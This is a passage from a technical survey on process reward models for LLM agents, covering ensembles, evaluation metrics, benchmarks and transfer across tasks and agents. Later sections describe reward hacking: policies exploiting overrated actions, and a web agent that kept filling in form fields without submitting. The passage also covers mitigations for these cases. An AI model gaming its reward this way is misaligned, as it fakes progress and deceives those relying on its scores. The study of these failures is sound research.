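ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld all involve moving around and handling objects with text commands, so data from one may well help with the others. WebShop has little in common with them. The combined model had five times as much data, but it also had to fit all five environments with adapters of the same rank. A higher rank might therefore reduce the loss on WebShop, though Shen and colleagues kept the rank at 16 for every model.

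### Ensembles

An ensemble is several PRMs that score the same step. A developer can use their average or lowest score, and can treat disagreement between them as a warning that the step is unlike the training data.

The benefit depends on how independent their errors are. If K models each have an error variance of σ² and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

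σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Averaging five models reduces the variance to 20% of its original value if their errors are independent, but only to 84% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

Choudhury tried to detect reward hacking with an ensemble of PRMs, each trained on a different part of his data. If only one of them had overrated the policy's new behaviour, the others should have scored it lower. Instead, all their scores kept rising during training. This is likely because different parts of one dataset share stock phrases, a labelling method and attempts by the same policy, so the models can all learn the same mistake.

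LoRA reduces the storage an ensemble needs. Five sets of rank-16 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B have about 92 million parameters in total, compared with about 7.7 billion for five complete models. Scoring still takes five passes through the network. The ensemble members share the same frozen weights, which probably makes their errors more alike. Training each member on a different environment should make them disagree more often, but would also make each one's training data less varied.

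## Testing the reward model before using it

Recorded attempts are enough to reveal many of a PRM's faults before it guides an agent. A full test goes in this order:

1. Divide the tasks into training, validation and test sets.
2. Measure the PRM's scores on the test tasks, alongside those of a trivial rival that only counts steps.
3. Train again with one whole environment left out, and measure the scores there.
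4. Let the PRM choose among complete attempts, and compare its choices with random and perfect ones.
5. Work out how large a difference could arise by chance.

### Split by task, never by step

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of steps to training and 20% to testing. In the earlier mug example, step 4 ("heat mug 1", target 0.90) might land in the test set while steps 3 and 5, with targets of 0.80 and 0.95, land in the training set. A model that recognises the attempt can average the two neighbouring targets and predict 0.875, which is off by only 0.025, without having learned anything about heating mugs. This shortcut is nearly always available, because a test step from the middle of an attempt has at least one neighbour in the training set with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96%.

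Splitting the data by attempt keeps neighbouring steps on the same side of the split, but information still leaks from the training data into the test data. Sixteen attempts at one task share a kitchen, an instruction and a level of difficulty, so a model can learn that attempts in this kitchen usually succeed. As with early stopping, everything from one task should therefore go on the same side. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule by keeping all examples from one instruction together.

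A leak of this kind may have affected a result in *AgentProcessBench*, the set of human step labels for tool-using agents. The benchmark has five attempts at each of 200 tasks. Training on 800 of these attempts raised a model's accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. If the attempts were split at random rather than by task, nearly every test attempt shared a task with at least one training attempt, and part of the gain may come from memorizing the tasks.

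When a reward model is tested on several agents, the held-out tasks should also be the same for every agent. Otherwise, the model could be trained on one agent's attempt at a task and tested on another agent's attempt at the same task. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) holds out the same third of tasks for all three of its agents.

### Leave out one environment at a time

With three environments, a developer would train three PRMs, each on two of the environments, and test each on the third. Reporting the three results separately is better than averaging them, since an average could hide that the method works in text games but fails on a shopping site.

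Closely related environments should be left out of training together. ALFWorld runs on TextWorld, so a PRM trained on one and tested on the other has already seen similar commands and replies.

Theory can't replace this test. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on how much worse a mathematics PRM does on new data than on its training data. The bound tightens with more examples, but it assumes all examples come independently from one distribution. Steps from the same attempt aren't independent, and examples from a new environment come from a different distribution.

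### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of action pairs in which the PRM gives the better action the higher score. Both actions in a pair start from the same state, and random guessing gets 50%.

| State | Better action | Worse action | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the countertop | take mug 1: 0.55 | take cup 1: 0.50 | yes |
| Holding the mug | go to microwave 1: 0.62 | go to fridge 1: 0.30 | yes |
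| Holding the hot mug | go to cabinet 1: 0.40 | go to drawer 1: 0.45 | no |

The accuracy here is 2/3, or 67%. It counts the narrow win at the countertop as much as the clear one at the microwave. It also does not reflect the drop from 0.62 to 0.40 between two good steps, and that drop could mislead a beam search that compares different states.

The chance level depends on the number of candidates. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) tests PRMs for web agents on five candidate actions per step and counts a step as right only if the preferred action gets the highest score, so random guessing gets 20%. If the comparisons were independent, a PRM that ranks the preferred action above each of the four alternatives 80% of the time would pass about 41% of steps (0.8⁴). A PRM can therefore score low on this test and still have respectable pairwise accuracy.

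### Area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve measures how well scores separate successful attempts from failed ones. The curve plots the share of successes scoring above each cut-off against the share of failures scoring above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each success with each failure makes six pairs. The success scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the area under the ROC curve is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

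Pooling attempts from different tasks can inflate the area under the ROC curve. For example, suppose an easy task has 9 successes in 10 attempts and a hard one has 1 in 10. A model that gives every easy attempt 0.9 and every hard attempt 0.1 has a pooled area of 0.90. Its area within each task is only 0.5, because it gives all attempts at the same task the same score. Best-of-N always chooses among attempts at one task, so the within-task area is the relevant one.

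Gill and colleagues therefore calculate the area within each task and average the results. They first run each task ten times and drop those where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because these have no pairs to compare. For a set of simulated medical cases, they also keep only tasks whose success rate falls when the agent has no tools. Otherwise the agent might know the diagnosis from the start, and a model could predict success without reading what the agent did.

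An area under the curve computed from final scores doesn't measure how good the scores of earlier steps are. A developer can check those by repeating the calculation with the scores after, say, step 5 and step 10. Fixed steps are more realistic than the halfway point, because nobody knows during a run where halfway is.

### Calibration

A PRM is calibrated if its scores match observed success rates. For example, about 70% of attempts that pass through a step scored 0.7 should succeed. To check this, a developer sorts the scores into bins and compares the average score in each bin with the share of successes. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by bin size. If 7 of 10 steps scored 0.9 lead to success, as do 3 of 10 steps scored 0.3, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.10.

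A reward model can have zero calibration error and still be useless for choosing actions. If half of all attempts succeed, a model that scores every step 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives every action the same score. Calibration error is also meaningful only for scores meant as probabilities of success, and the result applies only to the policy used in the test.

Gill and colleagues' model stops an attempt early when its predicted chance of success rises above 0.9 or falls below 0.1, so a calibrated model would be right about at least 90% of the attempts it stops. Theirs was right about 84% on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and 90% on BFCL, which tests calls to software functions. With cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2, it was right about 74% on τ²-Bench and 77% on BFCL. The model is somewhat overconfident, perhaps because it was trained on equal numbers of successes and failures regardless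 of the task's real success rate.

### EPIC distance

EPIC distance measures how far predicted rewards differ from true ones. The simplified form that Shen and colleagues use depends only on ρ, the correlation between the two:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Solving for the correlation gives ρ = 1 − 2D².

| EPIC distance D | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.707 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 |

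A distance of 0.707 means that predicted and true rewards are uncorrelated, though it can look like a mediocre result on a scale from 0 to 1. At higher distances, predictions tend to fall when true rewards rise.

Suppose the true rewards over four steps are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, and the PRM predicts 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The true rewards average 0.625 and the predictions average 0.35. At each step, multiply the true reward's deviation from its average by the prediction's deviation from its average. These products add up to 0.1. The squared deviations add up to 0.3125 for the true rewards and 0.05 for the predictions. The correlation is therefore 0.1/√(0.3125 × 0.05) = 0.8, and D = √((1 − 0.8)/2) ≈ 0.32.

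The prediction of 0.5 for a finished task doesn't increase the distance D, because correlation doesn't depend on shift or scale. Halving every prediction would leave D unchanged, so a low D doesn't mean the scores can be used as probabilities. A distance calculated within one attempt also can't show whether the PRM ranks different attempts correctly. If an attempt's true reward is zero throughout, its correlation is undefined, and the developer has to pool it with other attempts.

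### The rival that only counts steps

Every PRM should beat a baseline that ignores the text and gives scores that rise with the step number, such as rₜ = t/T for step t of a T-step attempt. But on expert attempts with labels of t/T, this baseline's distance from the labels is 0, so no trained model can do better.

A step counter's scores correlate less well with the labels once failed attempts are included. Pooling a six-step expert attempt with a six-step random attempt whose labels are all zero lowers the correlation to 0.40, which gives a distance of 0.55. Shen and colleagues report a distance of 0.540 for the step counter across five environments. A PRM with a distance above 0.540 on their data is less informative than a step counter.

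Length can also give away the outcome. The attempts in *AgentProcessBench* have these average lengths in steps:

| Source of the tasks | Failed attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several facts | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| GAIA, research questions | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| τ²-Bench | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| BFCL | 9.6 | 11.5 |

A reward model that simply gives higher scores to shorter attempts would probably look useful on the first three sources and harmful on BFCL. According to the benchmark, failed attempts on BFCL are cut short because a round ends as soon as the agent replies without calling a tool.

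A PRM's ROC area should be reported beside the ROC area calculated from attempt length alone. Another check is to pad an expert attempt with random steps, as Shen and colleagues do in their data. If the PRM's score keeps rising while the agent moves between empty drawers, the score probably reflects the number of steps.

### Controls for Best-of-N

A Best-of-N result is hard to interpret without controls on the same tasks. Picking at random among the same N attempts gives the agent's success rate without a reward model. Picking a successful attempt whenever there is one gives the highest success rate any reward model could achieve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5 and N = 5, the random pick succeeds 50% of the time and the perfect pick succeeds 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% of the time.

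The share of the gap that a reward model recovers is

(reward model − random pick) / (perfect pick − random pick)

A PRM that reaches 75% recovers (75 − 50)/(97 − 50) = 53% of the gap between the average success rate (50%) and a perfect pick (97%). The perfect-pick rate has to be calculated from the actual attempts, because agents with the same average can have different perfect-pick rates. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is also 50%, but a perfect pick gets 50% too, so there is nothing to recover.

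A single greedy attempt, in which the agent always takes its most likely output, is a different control from a random pick among sampled attempts. Sampling adds randomness, which can raise or lower the success rate by itself. Suppose the greedy attempt succeeds 45% of the time, a random pick 50% and the PRM's pick 60%. The PRM's pick beats the greedy attempt by 15 points, but 5 of those points come from sampling and 10 from the PRM.

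Comparing a trained reward model with an untrained, prompted judge shows whether the training was worthwhile. In Maze, a prompted judge reached 72% with Best-of-5, not far below the 80% that Xia and colleagues got with their PRM. Their main comparison doesn't include picking a candidate at random, so it's unclear how much of either result came from choosing well.

When attempts end in a short answer, the reward model can also be compared with a majority vote. *AgentProcessBench* used language models to choose among eight attempts at GAIA questions. The best selector first kept the attempts it judged successful, then compared their step labels. Its accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 49.1% for a majority vote and 77.4% for perfect selection. With the same two-stage method, one of the five judging models matched the majority vote and another did worse.

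These controls take more resources than a test on recorded pairs, which is still a useful filter. Li and colleagues found that reward models with higher accuracy on their pairs gave larger gains in Best-of-8, while those with accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse.

### How much could be chance

If a method solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is

√(p · (1 − p)/n)

The standard error is 8 percentage points for a success rate of 80% on 25 mazes, and 4.3 points for 50% on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks. The GAIA percentages above are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had 53 questions. If so, the standard error of the 64.2% score is 6.6 points, and its lead over a majority vote is eight questions.

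Testing two methods on the same tasks allows a more precise comparison. Suppose that on 100 tasks the PRM solves 12 that the judge misses, and the judge solves 4 that the PRM misses. The difference is 8 points, with a standard error of √(12 + 4 − 8²/100)/100, or 3.9 points. Treating the two results as separate samples would give a standard error of about 7 points and hide a difference that is probably real.

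Steps from the same attempt are not independent observations. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 steps from 50 attempts of 20 steps each carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5) = 95 independent steps. A simple way to account for this is to resample whole tasks with replacement many times and measure how much the result varies. For a claim about new environments, the sample size is the number of held-out environments, which is rarely more than six.

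### Benchmarks with step labels

*AgentProcessBench* has the strongest labels of the recent benchmarks, with human judgments on all 8,509 steps of its 1,000 attempts. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, including by noticing and repairing an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as inventing evidence or repeating a failed action unchanged.

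After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. For example, if an agent takes the cup instead of the mug, heating the cup and putting it in the cabinet are also errors, even if the agent does both well.

Two annotators labelled each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see labels from three language models, which might have influenced them. In a sample of 100 attempts, a separate group who worked without the models' labels agreed with the final labels on 84% of steps.

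The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched 81.6% of the step labels. People agree with each other at close to that rate, so the labels can't measure much further improvement. Finding the first error in an attempt is harder, and the same model found it in 65.8% of attempts. The benchmark's statistics imply that marking every step +1 would match a little over 60% of labels. Eight of the eleven open models did no better, scoring 60% or less.

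Smaller models can improve at finding the first error without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded three such models only for their final verdict on an attempt, and their first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. The gains were smaller than in mathematics. According to the paper, this is because an agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which leaves no clearly wrong step to find.

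*ToolPRMBench* contains 984 pairs of tool calls, one right and one wrong. Some of the wrong calls were made by a model that was allowed to deviate from a known solution at one step. Others come from complete failed attempts, where a language model located the first error and proposed a correction. Three language models then voted on each pair. In one pair, the agent has to copy files with a tool that works only inside the current folder. The right call changes folder first, although the wrong one looks more like progress.

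Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on part of the benchmark's own data, and it had the highest average accuracy, 78.6%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 75.1% and GPT-5 got 74.4%. The trained model's lead comes entirely from the BFCL pairs, where it got 86.4% and the other two scored below 50%. On the other three sources, GPT-5 averaged 84.5% and the trained model 76.0%. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had also voted on the labels, so their below-chance scores on BFCL are odd and make that part of the benchmark hard to trust.

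One benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen is *CUARewardBench*, which has 346 labelled steps. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 81.3% accuracy on it, against 77.7% for GPT-5, a difference of about 12 steps. Their method prompts a 27-billion-parameter model to group the steps by subgoal and judge each step using what happened after it. The same model got 67.3% and 70.8% with two standard prompts. Because the method needs later steps, it can help train an agent on finished attempts but can't choose the agent's next action.

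*SeekJudge* (2026) introduced a harder test, CUAStepBench, with 278 tasks in 177 applications. Only about 500 of its 5,000 steps are errors, so a model that labels every step correct would be 90% accurate. The benchmark uses F1 on the error steps instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are errors) and recall (the share of errors that the model flags). Flagging every step would give a precision of 10%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 18%.

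Shang and colleagues report an F1 of 39.9, with a precision of 30.6% and a recall of 57.2%. With 500 errors, that means finding about 286 and raising about 650 false alarms. A version of *SeekJudge* that combines two models scored 45.7. The benchmark is deliberately difficult because it keeps only tasks on which the models behind *SeekJudge* had low confidence.

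## Transfer within a known environment: new tasks, changed commands and other agents

A PRM can be applied to new tasks, reworded commands and other agents in the environments that supplied its training data. An agent that trains on the PRM's scores is another case, because its behaviour changes as it learns.

### New tasks

Xia and colleagues tested their PRM on new tasks with the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter policy that had generated the PRM's training data. Using the PRM to choose the best of five attempts raised the policy's score by 9.6 points on WebShop, 9.5 on ScienceWorld and 23.2 on ALFWorld. On ALFWorld, that means 31 more of the 134 tasks were solved, far more than chance would explain. Using an untrained judge of the same size to choose among five attempts gave a score of 64.9 on ALFWorld, lower than the 71.6 the policy got from a single attempt.

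Choudhury used Llama 3.2 3B for both the PRM and the policy. He trained them on ALFWorld's 3,257 training games and tested them on the unseen set, which has familiar chores in new rooms. One of his captions gives the size of the unseen set as 136 games, but the percentages fit 134.

| | Policy alone | PRM chooses among 16 actions per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on PRM scores | 64.9% | 67.9% |
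| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The PRM in the second row was trained only on attempts by the original policy, but it helped the round 1 policy solve 14 more games in new rooms. Its scores were therefore useful on new tasks and for a somewhat changed agent.

The policy alone improved most in round 2, when it solved 16 more games. Six of those were chores that involved cooling an object, four involved heating one, and four were simple pick-and-place chores. The policy didn't improve on chores with two objects in that round, and it still failed 6 of the 17 two-object games after round 3.

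Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model that Choudhury prompted himself, solved 76.1% of the games at the time, 13 fewer games than the round 2 policy. It had only a prompt, while the small model had trained on thousands of games involving the same six chores. The comparison shows how much training in a known environment helps, but it is weak evidence of which model is the better agent elsewhere.

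New rooms may not be much of a test, either. The STeCa agents described earlier solved slightly more unseen tasks than seen ones.

### Reworded commands

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents had memorised ALFWorld's commands by changing the wording of the commands but not their meaning. Xia and colleagues repeated this test with their PRM. They also updated the environment and the worked examples in the prompt, so the agent could read the new commands before it started.

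The training data for AgentGym and Agent-FLAN included ALFWorld. AgentRefine, Fu and colleagues' own agent, learned from synthetic environments in which it made mistakes and corrected them. All of these agents are based on Llama 3 8B. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Change | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine | Untuned Llama 3 8B | Untuned Llama 3 8B, PRM picks from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
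| None | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 | 22.4 | 54.5 |
| 1. "heat mug 1 using microwave 1" | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 54.5 |
| 2. "move to" for "go to" | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 24.6 | 53.0 |
| 3. "from countertop 1 take mug 1" | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 17.9 | 48.5 |
| 4. "mug1" for "mug 1" | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 | 17.9 | 49.3 |
| 5. ALFWorld training data removed | 5.9 | 1.5 | 44.8 | 22.4 | 54.5 |
| Average | 36.3 | 36.9 | 48.5 | 21.4 | 52.4 |

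Xia and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.7 for the PRM-guided agent, against 20.0 for AgentGym and 22.0 for Agent-FLAN. They conclude that this agent makes informed decisions, while the other two have memorised patterns.

"Rule 5" means retraining the model without any ALFWorld data, so it tests transfer to a new environment rather than to reworded commands. Excluding that row and the unchanged commands, the averages over the four rewordings are 37.5 for AgentGym, 38.2 for Agent-FLAN and 51.3 for the PRM-guided agent, so the ranking stays the same.

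The PRM-guided agent's success and progress scores for rule 5 are identical to its original scores. Xia and colleagues probably reused the original numbers, since their policy had no ALFWorld training to remove. But their PRM was trained on ALFWorld, so this row doesn't measure how the PRM would perform without that training.

A larger problem is that the policy behind the PRM was not fine-tuned. Xia and colleagues' table has no row for that policy alone, but Fu and colleagues tested the same model, and its scores varied about as little (a standard deviation of 2.68) but were much lower. Rules 3 and 4, which lowered the PRM-guided agent's score, also lowered the untuned model's. Much of the steadiness therefore seems to come from the policy.

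Subtracting one column from the other gives an estimate of the PRM's contribution, which is 32.1 points with the original commands and between 28.4 and 31.4 with the rewordings. If the PRM had depended on exact phrases, the difference should have shrunk much more. The estimate is rough because the two papers' set-ups differ. On the original commands, the untuned model completed 51.1% of the average task in Xia and colleagues' tests and 46.1% in Fu's, so the PRM's real gain is probably somewhat smaller.

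The PRM-guided agent also had five attempts per task, while the others had one. Extra attempts help a lot on ALFWorld. When Fu and colleagues gave AgentGym ten attempts and counted the best, its success rate rose from 61.9% to 99.3%. A fairer test would give every agent five attempts and use the same PRM to choose among them. AgentRefine reached 48.5% with a single attempt, which shows that a fine-tuned policy need not be brittle.

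A more direct test would score reworded steps without running an agent. *EST-PRM* (2026) changes the text of reasoning steps without affecting their correctness and checks whether a PRM's scores stay the same. For ALFWorld, a developer could reword the commands in recorded attempts, for example by changing "go to" to "move to", and score both versions. If "heat mug 1 with microwave 1" gets 0.90 and "heat mug 1 using microwave 1" gets 0.60, the PRM depends on the wording, regardless of the agent's success rate.

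### Other agents

Xia and colleagues also used their PRM, without retraining it, to choose among attempts by other models. The table shows each agent's average score over nine tasks with a single attempt, followed by the change when the PRM chooses one of five attempts. The last three columns show the change in the environments that supplied the PRM's training data.

| Agent | Alone | Change, all nine | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
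|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 62.4 | +12.6 | +6.1 | +23.5 | +27.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 52.7 | +8.8 | +4.6 | +16.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.1 | +7.2 | +3.9 | +15.6 | +12.5 |
| AgentGen, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 38.6 | +5.9 | +4.7 | +15.9 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | +6.8 | +10.9 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | +2.9 | +11.1 | −2.5 | −3.8 |

Xia and colleagues emphasise that stronger agents gain more, so experience from a cheap model can help an expensive one. Stronger agents do gain more in the overall average and on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but on WebShop the two weakest agents gain the most.

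One likely reason is that a reward model can only choose from the attempts the agent produces. The 1-billion-parameter agent scored 4.0 on ScienceWorld, where attempts are long. At that level, five attempts will usually all fail, so picking the best one achieves little. WebShop attempts average three turns and earn partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements. The same agent scored 22.1 there, so its attempts probably varied more.

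The PRM may also be less accurate for agents much weaker than the fine-tuned policy that generated its training data. These agents get into situations that the policy rarely reached, such as issuing the same invalid command twenty times.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which studies reasoning about images and text, separates two sources of error. Let r be the PRM's score for a partial attempt, q₁ the true chance of success if the labelling policy continues, and q₂ the chance if the agent now in use continues. Then

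r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first term is the PRM's own error and the second is the mismatch between the two policies. Suppose that after "take mug 1" the labelling policy succeeds 70% of the time and a weak agent 30%. If the PRM predicts 0.75, its score is 0.45 too high for the weak agent, with 0.05 due to the PRM's own error and 0.40 to the mismatch. The paper found that scores were too high for a weak policy, especially on unfamiliar problems.

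The mismatch matters most when the PRM scores unfinished attempts. Once an attempt is over, no agent has to continue it, so q₁ and q₂ are the same. Xia and colleagues tested other agents on complete attempts, which is easier than choosing between actions partway through an attempt. The ranking would also stay the same if the PRM overestimated every candidate by the same amount.

The averages obscure one large failure. On ToolQuery, which supplied no training data, the PRM's choices lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score by 31.7 points, from 80.0 to 48.3, on 60 tasks. Four of the other five agents improved on ToolQuery, and the 1-billion-parameter agent fell by only 2.9 points. Qwen2.5 14B improved in all eight other environments, so the failure seems specific to this agent on ToolQuery. If the agent's sampled attempts were about as good as its single attempt, the PRM chose among them much worse than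 chance, perhaps because it favours some feature that accompanies failure in this model's tool calls. Xia and colleagues don't explain the failure. Developers using a PRM with a new agent should first compare the PRM's choices with random ones.

### An agent that trains on the scores

Another model's habits are at least fixed. A policy that trains on the PRM's scores keeps changing, which gives reward hacking time to develop.

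In each round, Choudhury's policy maximises the average PRM score minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy:

E[Q(s, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_prev)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In a single state, the policy that maximises this expression is

π(a | s) = π_prev(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z

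where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies an action's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so a rare action with too high a score can become common.

Suppose the agent at the countertop takes the mug 50% of the time, takes the cup 49% of the time and examines the mug 1% of the time. The PRM correctly scores taking the mug at 0.8 and taking the cup at 0.4. It scores examining the mug at 1.0, although the true value is 0.1 because this agent then tends to keep examining it. The formula gives:

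| Penalty | Share of "examine mug 1" | Average PRM score | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.2 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.1 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| β = 0.05 | 52% | 0.90 | 0.43 |

As the penalty weakens, the PRM score keeps rising while the true success rate first rises and then falls. Choudhury saw the same pattern as training progressed in the run where success fell from 82% to 70%. He attributes such reward hacking to either the policy moving too far from the attempts the PRM was trained on or the PRM being trained on too few attempts.

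To address the first cause, his method uses the penalty to keep the policy close to the previous round's policy, whose attempts trained the current PRM, rather than to the original one. It also retrains the PRM on new attempts after each round. If the policy has started examining the mug in 5% of cases, the new data contains many examples of what follows, and the PRM can learn to score that step near 0.1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a related method, Cooper, which updates the policy and the reward model together.

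Success plateaued within each round but rose from one round to the next, by 9.0, 11.9 and 2.2 points. Choudhury attributes the plateaus to the agent exploiting the PRM, and the small third gain to the limits of a 3-billion-parameter model.

With the first PRM, the policy reached 73.9% success in ordinary training. In another of his experiments, with the same PRM and starting policy, success reached 82% when half of the training states came from an expert's attempts, and 84% when an extra prompt told the agent to try different strategies. The first plateau was therefore at least partly due to a lack of exploration. Some of the second round's gain may have come from training on better attempts, not only from corrected scores.

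### More candidates, and when they stop helping

Choosing among more candidates also favours overrated ones, even if the policy never changes. Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed, 48% fail in ordinary ways, and 2% fail in a way that gets the highest PRM score of all. If the PRM ranks everything else correctly, Best-of-N succeeds when there is at least one success and no overrated failure:

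P(success) = 0.98ᴺ − 0.48ᴺ

The success rate is 50% with one attempt, 88% with five, 72% with 16 and 27% with 64, so a flaw that has little effect with five attempts can make a larger search fail most of the time.

Published results differ on how soon this happens. In Choudhury's tests, using the PRM to choose among 16 actions per turn added 10.4 points after round 1 but only about 3 after rounds 2 and 3. He attributes the smaller gains to actions that the PRM scored too high and to how few games were left to solve. After round 3, the policy alone failed 16 games, and using the PRM to choose its actions reduced that to 12.

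Xia and colleagues increased N, the number of complete attempts the PRM chooses from, on the PDDL planning games. Results with their explicit PRM kept improving as N grew, while results with the implicit one got worse once N was large. The explicit PRM's results started low, though, since its choice among five attempts had scored below a single attempt made without it.

Xi and colleagues compared three reward models in beam search. One predicts only the outcome, another gives every step the final reward of its attempt, and the third is their own PRM. They tested them in WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft, where the agent uses text commands to craft Minecraft items from available ingredients. The figures below are for a 3-billion-parameter agent.

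| Environment and reward model | 2 kept × 2 tried | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, outcome model | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| WebShop, final reward at every step | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| WebShop, Xi's PRM | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI, outcome model | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.7 |
| BabyAI, final reward at every step | 72.7 | 84.9 | 89.1 |
| BabyAI, Xi's PRM | 84.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft, outcome model | 38.1 | 41.2 | 43.3 |
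| TextCraft, final reward at every step | 39.1 | 40.2 | 44.3 |
| TextCraft, Xi's PRM | 47.4 | 51.5 | 56.7 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that rival models tend to stall or get worse with more computation while theirs improves steadily. Their PRM improves in every row, but the evidence that the rivals stall or get worse is mixed. Both rivals improved throughout on TextCraft, and one gained more than Xi's PRM on BabyAI. The falls on WebShop are 2 and 4.5 points on 100 tasks, which could be due to chance. The one clear decline is the much larger fall described earlier, for an outcome model with 0.5 billion parameters.

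### Step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

Xi and colleagues also used their PRM to train a 3-billion-parameter agent on BabyAI and TextCraft with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Training was more stable and reached higher scores than with the rival reward models, which led to unstable training or slower improvement.

However, Xi and colleagues used the PRM's score for the final step as the reward for the whole attempt, so the agent received no reward along the way. The result shows that the PRM was better at scoring finished attempts during training, but the experiment did not test what happens when every step's score counts toward the reward.

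When every step score counts toward the reward, an agent can keep collecting reward without finishing its task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a web agent that earned a reward for each useful-looking step. It kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form.

The scores from the mug task show why. They add up to 4.95 over the six steps of the successful run. An agent that walks back and forth for 30 steps, at 0.60 each, collects 18. A Q-value already includes the expected final reward, so adding Q-values counts the same success again at every step. There are several ways to avoid this:

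- Compare actions only within a turn. Choudhury's policy update does this, so a longer attempt doesn't earn a larger total.
- Reward the change in score. The changes over an attempt add up to the last score minus the first, so walking in a circle earns nothing.
- Credit each step with the lowest score from there to the end. The survey reports that adding up step rewards is a main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and that using the minimum greatly reduces it. Extra steps can never raise a minimum.

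*PRPO* (2026) argues that taking the minimum discards most of what the PRM predicts, especially the higher scores. It attributes the early collapse of training on process rewards alone to fluctuations in the scores, which give the policy conflicting signals. It combines process rewards with the final outcome instead.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using each of three fixed PRMs as the reward, without access to correct answers. Accuracy began at about 53% in every run and fell to between 0% and 2.2% within 40 training steps. One run had improved to 55.2% at step 20, so a short trial would have looked encouraging.

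Agents in simulated environments have less need to take that risk, because the environment reports whether the task succeeded. But a strict rule that gives step rewards only in successful attempts brings back the original problem, since an agent that always fails learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding progress even in failed attempts, as long as a program checks the state of the environment and not just the text of the action. For example, filling in a form field would count once the site had stored a valid entry. Rewards for efficiency would depend on reaching the goal, and this condition would apply strictly once the agent sometimes succeeds.

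### PRMs that are harder to exploit

Other projects try to make the PRM itself more robust, mostly in mathematics. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without labels and used it as a reward for several policy models. The policies quickly learned to exploit a PRM trained on correct labels. Reward hacking still occurred with the unsupervised PRM, but it was less frequent and usually less severe. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with the unsupervised PRM gave 4% higher accuracy than training it on verified final answers.

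*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge PRMs by the policies they produce, not just by how well they match step labels. Its method, PRISM, trains the PRM on contrasts between good and bad steps and adds bad steps that are hard to recognise, without new human labels. The mug example shows why this is useful, since a single overrated action there did more damage than many small errors would have.

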